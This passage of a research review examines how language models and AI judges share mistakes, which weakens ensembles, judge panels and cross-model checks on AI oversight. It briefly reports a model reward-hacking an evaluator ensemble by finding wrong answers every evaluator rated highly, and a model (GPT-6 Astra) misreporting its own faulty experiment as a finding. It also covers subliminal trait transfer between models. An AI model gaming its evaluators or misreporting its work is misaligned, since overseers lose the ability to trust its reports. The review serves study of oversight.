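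Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested all 31 possible panels drawn from five automatic evaluators, with each panel choosing among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. With 32 answers, the panel of five picked a correct one about 2.8 percentage points more often than a single evaluator did on average, and no more elaborate way of combining scores reliably beat the plain average. In a separate test, panels of four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators. The accuracy gain was modest, but the test was also hard, because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

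An ensemble of evaluators can stop helping if a model trains against it for long enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from the judgments of several evaluators instead of from an answer key. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, just as it had with a single evaluator, because the model had found wrong answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

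The need to save computation pushes developers towards less diverse ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that save computation by sharing one network and giving each member its own final layer or small set of added weights. The members therefore share a base, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, ensembles with a shared base helped less than those without one.

### Learning from another model's answers

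A model trained on another model's answers learns the wrong ones along with the right ones. If a developer tunes a "student" on the answers of a "teacher" that wrongly dates a bridge to 1931, the student will probably say 1931 too, and the teacher will be a poor judge of the student's work because it has the same error. Careful filtering of the teacher's answers can remove errors that somebody recognises.

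Some traits pass from a teacher model to a student even when the training data is filtered. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. In a typical experiment, a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers delete every output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before.

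The theory depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change Δ, which produces the trait. For an input unrelated to the trait, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher's trait and will usually move it closer, whatever the input was about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

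Follow-up work shows that common starting weights make the effect much stronger but are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of experiments with number sequences on versions of Pythia, a small open language model. They counted how often a student named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any of the comparison students, whose teachers had no such preference:

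| What teacher and student had in common | Share of runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect also transferred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, in 14% of runs. Students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its finished text. Developers increasingly train on these probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that transfer is most consistent within one model, and possible between models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

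Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In their experiments on larger models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt contained the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

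Agents can pick up the same mistakes by copying errors that are visible in their training data. This is easy to explain, and it is probably more important than the hidden route, in which a model picks up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. The hidden route is real, but the experiments mostly concern favourite animals and don't establish that a factual error or a flaw in reasoning would spread the same way.

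### Tuning that narrows the range of answers

Post-training can also make errors more alike by concentrating probability on one answer. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and before tuning it is wrong 40% of the time on half of them and 60% of the time on the rest. Tuning then makes the likelier answer almost certain, so the two error rates become 2% and 98%. The average error rate stays at 50%, but the variance in error rate across questions rises from 0.01 to 0.23, and the error correlation ρ between two copies of the model rises from 0.04 to 0.92. As a result, the two copies go from disagreeing often to almost never disagreeing.

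*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures this narrowing on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The study drew ten answers to each question and checked whether all ten meant the same thing. They did on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the tuned version. In another model, the share rose from 0.0% in the base version to 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after training on preferred and rejected answers. But tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Tülu 3 showed hardly any narrowing.

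One proposed cause is typicality bias among raters. People tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so preference tuning rewards the most typical answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that treats this bias as a root cause of the narrowing in models' outputs.

Different models don't always settle on the same answer. When writing fiction, for example, Gemma favours the name Elara, while some other models favour Elias. But most models choose option C too often when there is no reason to prefer it, and many choose "Maybe" over "Yes" or "No", according to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). If several judges choose option C whenever they are unsure, their wrong guesses will match even though they share no false belief.

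Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. But they criticize stronger claims that language models have become uniform, pointing out that nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and people compare time to a river too. There is good evidence that tuning narrows the answers of some individual models, but much weaker evidence that it makes different models wrong in the same way.

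### Questions that are hard for any model

Some shared errors may be unrelated to a shared pipeline. A question can be ambiguous, have a wrong official answer, or require information that no training text contains. The difficulty function θ is high for such questions in every pipeline, so a more diverse panel will not remove these errors.

Shared mistakes also become a larger part of the remaining errors as models improve. Suppose better training cuts the trap panel's error rate on ordinary questions from 12.5% to 2% but doesn't change its error rate on the traps. Each agent's overall error rate falls from 30% to 21.6%, while the error correlation rises from 0.58 to 0.91. The correlation rises because the agents make fewer of the scattered errors that differed between them, even though they are no more alike on the traps than before.

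This may partly explain why *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, even across companies and architectures. Leading models may also learn from increasingly similar data, and comparing finished models can't separate the two effects. The image classifiers give some reason for optimism, because many photographs that looked hard when every network had similar training were easy for a network with different training.

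### Can training push agents apart?

An obvious idea is to reward the members of an ensemble for disagreeing while they train. The case for it is a piece of algebra. If several models each give a numerical score, then

(average score − truth)² = average of (score − truth)² − average of (score − average score)²

The last term measures how far the members differ. If two models score an answer 5 and 9 and its true quality is 6, their average score of 7 has a squared error of 1. The models' individual squared errors average 5, and the spread between their scores accounts for the difference of 4. For a given level of individual error, more disagreement means a better average. Negative correlation learning uses this by subtracting a weighted version of the last term from the error that training minimizes.

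The benefit of disagreement holds "for a given level of individual error", but rewarding disagreement can raise that error. With a weight of 1, training depends only on the average, so scores of 4 and 8 for an answer worth 6 are as good as two scores of 6. Each model is then worse on its own, and their disagreement is no longer a useful warning, because they disagree about an answer that the average gets exactly right. With a weight above 1, the models can keep lowering the total by moving further apart. And if both models wrongly score an answer 8, pushing them to 7 and 9 leaves the average at 8, so the shared error remains.

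Disagreement is more limited when judges vote on yes-or-no questions, because two judges can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Two judges with 5% error rates can therefore disagree on at most 10% of questions. Training them to disagree on 20% would require their error rates to add up to at least 20%.

Giving each member different data can also backfire if each member gets less of it. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nixon and colleagues, in which an ensemble of neural networks trained on random subsets of a dataset did no better than one network trained on all of it. In their own experiments, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues improved accuracy without rewarding disagreement, by combining networks that were good in different ways. A ResNet-50 had 76.5% accuracy and ALIGN, a network trained on captioned images, had 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%.

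A weaker model can therefore be worth adding if its training is different enough. Adding ALIGN to one network raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9%. Adding it to another, which started at 82.9%, raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. The study lists that second network and ALIGN as having the same source of training data.

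## How often do different language models make the same mistake?

Two models that are each right on 95% of four-option questions will agree on about 90% of them even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. Two models that are each right on 80% will agree on about 65%. High agreement is therefore mostly a sign of accuracy, and detecting shared mistakes requires a more specific measure.

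### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and each gets 80 right. They are both right on 70, each is right alone on another 10, and both are wrong on the last 10. The measures below depend on how many of those last 10 wrong answers match:

| Measure | No matches | Six matches | Ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0% | 60% | 100% |
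| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CAPA | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. If there were only one question that both models got wrong, they would score 100% if they chose the same wrong option.

Error consistency measures how much more often two models succeed or fail on the same questions than chance would predict. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, the second figure would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The score divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, giving (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. It treats two different wrong answers the same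 as two matching ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that separates them, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. For each question, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right answer, and every question has k options, then

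expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The division by k − 1 assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. In the middle column of the table, if each model is certain of its answers, observed agreement is 0.76 and expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, which gives a CAPA of 0.31. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also depends on the models' confidence. Two identical models score 0 if they give each answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 50%. A low CAPA can therefore mean that the models are unsure rather than different.

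### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, using questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. Most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, and all the HELM questions had four.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
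| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above that chance level | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A customer who used one model to check the other would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

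A regression estimated how traits of a pair relate to this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where the architecture was often unknown, coming from the same company added 2.2. Compared with two models of average accuracy, two models one standard deviation more accurate agreed on 5.0 points more of their shared errors on Hugging Face and 13.6 points more on HELM. These and a few related traits accounted for 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

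### Judges, students and employers

Shared errors distort test scores when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. The judge then wrongly credits the other model wherever the two make the same mistake, and wrongly penalises it wherever only the other model is right. So

score from the judge − true accuracy = share with the same wrong answer − share where only the evaluated model is right

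Suppose a judge that is right on 90% of four-option questions uses its own answers to grade a model that is right on 60%. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same wrong answer on 1.3% of questions and only the weaker model would be right on 6%, so the judge would score it at about 55%. If they instead give the same wrong answer on 6% and only the weaker model is right on 2%, the judge scores it at 64%, above its true accuracy. Kim and colleagues found this second pattern throughout HELM, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

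Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges graded written answers. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, as measured by CAPA, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is good evidence that leaving a judge's own model out of a ranking does not make the judge neutral. It doesn't prove that similarity causes the bias, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

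A model also tends to learn less from another model that makes the same mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, a small model trained for a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from the labels. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The gains were smaller when the two models were more alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy.

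Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which models screen applicants. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poor candidates whom the models were right to reject.

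In a version where each firm filled one vacancy, the firms hired the best candidates when each used a recent model from a different company. These models were more alike than randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy mattered more. Firms did worst when they all used the same model. However, applicants who found a job in that case got one they liked better, because the same few people received several offers and could choose.

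### Newer tests in law, trading and forecasting

The leaderboard data end with models from around the end of 2024. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 expert-reviewed multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

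Manrique and colleagues are only partly right that voting does not help because the models fail together. The average model scored 74.6%, and the vote scored almost ten points higher. Fifteen independent voters with that average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, and shared errors are the main reason the vote fell so far short. But the vote also scored lower than the best model because it gave equal weight to two models that scored below 60%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

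A more extreme case comes from the stock market. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily Buy or Sell calls on 24 large stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. On the 177 occasions when all three made a call on the same stock and the outcome was known, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from three independent voters as accurate as the individual models.

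This correlation shows that the three models all tended to recommend buying, but not that they misread the same facts about a company. More than 95% of the joint calls were unanimous Buys, and three programs that printed "Buy" every day would have an error correlation of exactly 1. In either case, a second and third Buy gave a trader almost no extra information. The sample is also small, and many of the 20-day periods over which Zhang scored the calls overlap.

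Forecasting studies have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for people. But a forecaster's error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome, so two people who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about the events. Kim and colleagues' correlation of about 0.65 for résumé ratings has the same weakness. They subtracted the same human rating from both models' scores, so any mistake by the human rater counts as an error that the models share.

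### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models can give similar answers without making a mistake when a question has no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In one example, metaphors about time from 25 models reportedly fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

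Part of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues used software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how closely two texts match, up to a maximum of 1. Their baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically scored about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. These typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, the level at which Jiang and colleagues counted answers as converging. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the answers fell into two groups. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

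Models that use similar wording and ideas might also make similar errors. Tieman and Markou tested this with 38 models, using open-ended answers to predict which pairs would choose the same wrong option on ten unrelated benchmarks. They measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, after correcting for length and how often each character appeared. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose answers compressed less well together shared fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). When they held this measure fixed, similarity in meaning did not predict shared errors. Groups of five models chosen because their answers compressed less well together gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

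### Wrong answer keys

If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. This matters most for accurate models, because they have few real errors to dilute it. Suppose 3% of the questions in a four-option test have a wrong key, and two models make completely unrelated errors:

| True accuracy of each model | Agreement when both are marked wrong | CAPA |
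|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.35 |

Wrong answer keys alone can therefore make errors seem more alike as models improve. They probably explain little of the trend that Goel and colleagues report, since even a fairly strong model in their sample, Llama-3.1-70B, got about half of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong. Questions with wrong keys should also be concentrated among those that most models miss, yet average CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. For models that score above 90%, it would be unwise to interpret a high rate of matching errors without checking the key.

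The hardest questions in the Colombian test suggest that shared mistakes can have mixed causes. Of the ten questions that the fewest models got right, two depended on a document that the models had not received, and one on a court ruling too recent for their training data. In two more, the right answer was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a specific option. Manrique and colleagues judged one question ambiguous and another a matter of contested doctrine. Another question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Only some of these mistakes are blind spots that better training could remove.

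### Tempting options and the multiple-choice format

Kim's study calculates chance levels by treating all wrong options as equally attractive, but test writers usually include at least one plausible mistake. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of the wrong answers and the others 12.5% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same wrong option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right, and that more accurate models may be more likely to choose them.

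This changes how we should explain the 60%, but the agreement can still do harm. If most models tend to pick the same wrong option, they share a blind spot, and a panel of them will vote for that option. Such options also make it harder to tell whether one pair of models is more prone to shared errors than another. To compare pairs, Tieman and Markou estimated a separate chance level for each pair from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched on the same questions. Their measure therefore removes errors common to nearly all models and keeps the differences between pairs.

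Models can also give matching answers because they tend to choose the same letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. Some groups of questions tended to be right or wrong together even after Ali adjusted for each question's difficulty and each model's overall skill. The strongest of these patterns followed the letter of the right answer, not the content of the question. Much of that pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

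When Ali counted a question as right only if a model answered it correctly in all four arrangements, only a borderline pattern remained. It disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each set of near-duplicates, such as successive releases of the same model. A cluster of errors therefore may not reflect missing knowledge. The result doesn't show that models fail on different questions, because the method excludes errors that occur because some questions are harder for all models.

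Models also share errors on questions without lettered options. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models whether single claims were true or false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, and that their errors had a correlation of 0.25. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims on average when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing whether two models came from the same family helped little in predicting how many false claims they would both accept.

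### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on two benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of one of them. A version of CAPA that ignores probabilities also rose, so the greater confidence of better models doesn't fully explain the trend. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models, which fits the evidence that tuning can introduce shared errors. But one alternative measure that compares the models' full sets of probabilities showed no clear trend.

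Kim's data are also less uniform than the headline result suggests. When both models are wrong, more accurate pairs agree more often on both leaderboards. A second regression, in the paper's appendix, measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the questions that at least one of them missed. This measure is more useful for choosing a checker because it counts the errors that the second model would have caught. On HELM, more accurate pairs still matched more often. On Hugging Face, two models one standard deviation above average accuracy matched no more often than two models one standard deviation below it. Both kinds of pair matched more often than two average models, so the pattern there looks like an effect of sharing an unusual level of accuracy, whether high or low.

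The newer studies do not show whether the rise has continued. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that models resemble others of similar ability more than others from the same company. But they grouped the models by raw agreement, which counts shared correct answers as well as shared mistakes. Opus was right on 86.9% of the questions and Gemini on 90.5%, so the two had to agree on at least 77% of the test even if they never missed the same question. The low number of effective votes in Kohli's panel suggests that correlation is still strong, but not that it has grown. A proper test would repeat the comparison on this year's models, with checked answer keys and questions hard enough that even the best models make many real mistakes.

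## Do judge panels and second models catch shared mistakes?

The nine judges in Kohli's study voted on 1,000 sentence pairs, and their vote was right on 72.0%, hardly more than the best single judge. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94%. On three other sets of 1,000 questions, the same panel also did worse than it would have with independent errors.

### One panel on four datasets

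The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The 1,000 sentence pairs came from MNLI, and SNLI has pairs of the same kind. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. For MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the right answer is the most common of 100 human labels. In RewardBench, the task is to choose the better of two answers to a request, and the answer key is fixed.

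| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation ρ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On three of the four datasets, one judge clearly beat the whole panel, but a user needs labelled examples to find out which one. On MNLI, the panel's vote was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a judge picked at random, which would be right on 67.5% of items on average.

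Most of the benefit came from the first few judges. Random groups of five from the panel were worth 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding the other four judges raised this only to 2.18. A much larger panel was worth about the same. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI and found them worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, respectively.

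Kohli also tried rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and sampling answers more randomly, but each change still left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, with 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy.

### What independent judges would have scored

The predictions in the last row of the table come from a null model, a simulation of what would happen if the judges' errors were unrelated. For the datasets with human labels, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed, then counted how often each judge gave each label, separately for each group and each correct answer. The simulation drew each judge's vote from those frequencies, independently of the other judges' votes, and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times for each item. The simulated judges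 therefore make the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, and equally often, but their mistakes fall on the same items only by chance.

The simulated judges can still all err more often on the items that divided people. This accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI with three groups, and 13.5% with ten. Across the datasets, 66% to 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained.

These figures don't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because Kohli measures difficulty differently. Eckhardt and Lee's theory explains shared failures entirely by some inputs being harder than others, but their difficulty function θ is the chance that a model fails on an item, while Kohli groups items by how much people disagree about them. A sentence pair can be easy for people and hard for almost every model. The small share attributed to difficulty means that human disagreement poorly predicts which items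 the judges will miss together, but some items may still be much harder for models than others.

### Is the human majority a fair standard?

Some of the panel's shared errors are answers that many annotators also chose. If 45 people in 100 label a pair "neutral" and 40 label it "contradiction", a judge that answers "contradiction" counts as wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of items that people disagreed on most. On average, 35% of the annotators chose the panel's answer. On 28 items across the three datasets, the two most popular labels were exactly tied, and the official answer depended on the order a program stored them in. Switching all 28 to the other tied label would have changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

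But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a human majority, gave the lowest figure of all. The judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction". It was the panel's answer in 26 of the 51 cases where every judge was wrong, though it was the right answer for only 16.5% of the items.

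People appear to be more independent than models. Kohli randomly drew ten of the 100 human labels for each item and treated them as a panel. Ten people gave 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. By the same formula, nine people would give about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, roughly twice as many as nine models.

This comparison favours people because the answer key comes from human annotators. When there are two labels and the right answer is whichever one most annotators chose, most annotators can't be wrong on any item, while most models can be wrong on many. If the answer key came from a majority of 100 models instead, the models would probably look more independent and the people less so.

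Li and colleagues compare the panel's vote shares with the shares of the human labels instead of choosing a single right answer. They add up the squared differences and calculate how many randomly chosen people would be expected to come equally close. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels. The expected squared error of one random person, who gives a single label, is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. For m people it is 0.54/m. A panel that splits 90%, 10% and 0% has an error of 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, so it comes as close as 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9, people.

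By this measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Another panel of 32, judging whether online comments were toxic, was worth 1.5 people.

A figure here can be low partly because the models don't reproduce human disagreement, which isn't always a mistake. In the example above, a panel that unanimously chose the most popular label would be worth only 2.1 people, although the majority standard would count its answer as correct. The two standards have different weaknesses, but both show that a large panel provides much less information than its size suggests.

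### Counting the votes differently

If some judges are more reliable than others, or some merely repeat one another, a better voting rule could give them different weights. Kohli tested three such rules:

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
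| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Weighting votes by accuracy changed almost nothing because the judges' weights were so similar. On MNLI, they ranged from about 0.64 for the worst judge to about 0.72 for the best. The four best judges had a combined weight of 2.78, so they could never outvote the five worst, whose combined weight was 3.30. The weights could decide only tied votes, and the panel tied on just 11 of the 1,000 items, so this was a weak test of how much labelled examples can help. On the other three datasets, a user with such examples would have done better by using them to find the best judge.

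Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, needs no labelled examples. It estimates the right answers from the votes, uses those answers to estimate each judge's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the answers, and repeats. But it assumes that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. If most judges make the same mistake, the method tends to treat the mistake as the right answer and give less weight to the judges who disagreed. On AlphaNLI, it gained 0.8 points, which closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. Kohli's conclusion that established methods close at most 11% of the gap comes from this result.

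That conclusion does not cover the last rule in the table, which gives less weight to judges whose errors duplicate those of others. This rule closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers it unstable. A user could not have known in advance which result to expect.

Kohli argues that the problem lies in the votes themselves, which amount to about two independent opinions, and that no weighting can produce a third. The number of effective votes doesn't limit accuracy, though. All the judges were wrong on 5.1% of the MNLI items, so a perfect rule for choosing among their answers would have been right on 94.9%. On 22.9% of the items, at least one judge was right but the panel was wrong. The tested rules failed because they couldn't identify when a minority was right, and the votes alone may contain too little information to do so.

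Other rules use more information or make different assumptions. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, models what the judges have in common. Kohli did not test it but reports that it reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. Yang and colleagues' system, which recovered some minority answers, had another model compare the evidence behind the answers, which a rule based only on votes cannot do.

Choosing different judges may help more than changing their weights. Li and colleagues scored every panel of five or seven from their 32 judges on each of four datasets. In all eight cases, some panels were both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing at most two members of that panel raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. When they chose swaps to increase diversity without losing accuracy, they replaced judges from the top six with judges ranked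 between 15th and 32nd, because the top judges largely duplicated one another. The improvement would probably be smaller on new questions, since Li and colleagues picked each winner from thousands of candidates and scored it on the same items they used to pick it.

### Small judges against one large judge

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result in favour of panels. A panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge and cost less than a seventh as much.

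Verga and colleagues asked whether several small models can replace a large one, while Kohli asked whether a panel can beat its own best member. The two results are compatible because a panel of small models can replace a large model without beating its own best member. Verga and colleagues' 2024 result supports panels mainly as a way to save money, and it applies to the models and prices of that time.

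Verga and colleagues also found that the panel was less biased towards its own members' answers. A judge's preference for its own work counts for less when models from other families vote too. This remains a good reason to use more than one model, because recent models still have the bias. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by its standard for employees. None of the models met that standard, and models also preferred their own output to better human work.

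*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra made an error that self-review could easily miss. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If GPT-6 Astra reviewed this report with the same misunderstanding, it would find nothing wrong. A different model might notice the faulty limit, unless it misread the missing answers in the same way. Goel and colleagues found that judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves, so changing the judge may reduce the bias without removing it.

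### How often a second model objects

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often one model in a pair would catch the other's mistakes, which a panel's accuracy doesn't show. They paired up their 15 open models, which ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and used the probes that read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity.

On average, the second model's probe rejected only 39% to 43% of the false claims that the more accurate probe had accepted, depending on the type of probe. Such a check is useful, but it misses more than half of the errors that get past the first probe. Gorbett and colleagues took their claims from fixed datasets and not from either model, so, as they acknowledge, the result might be worse when one model reviews text that another has written.

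### Contradictions that reveal a shared error

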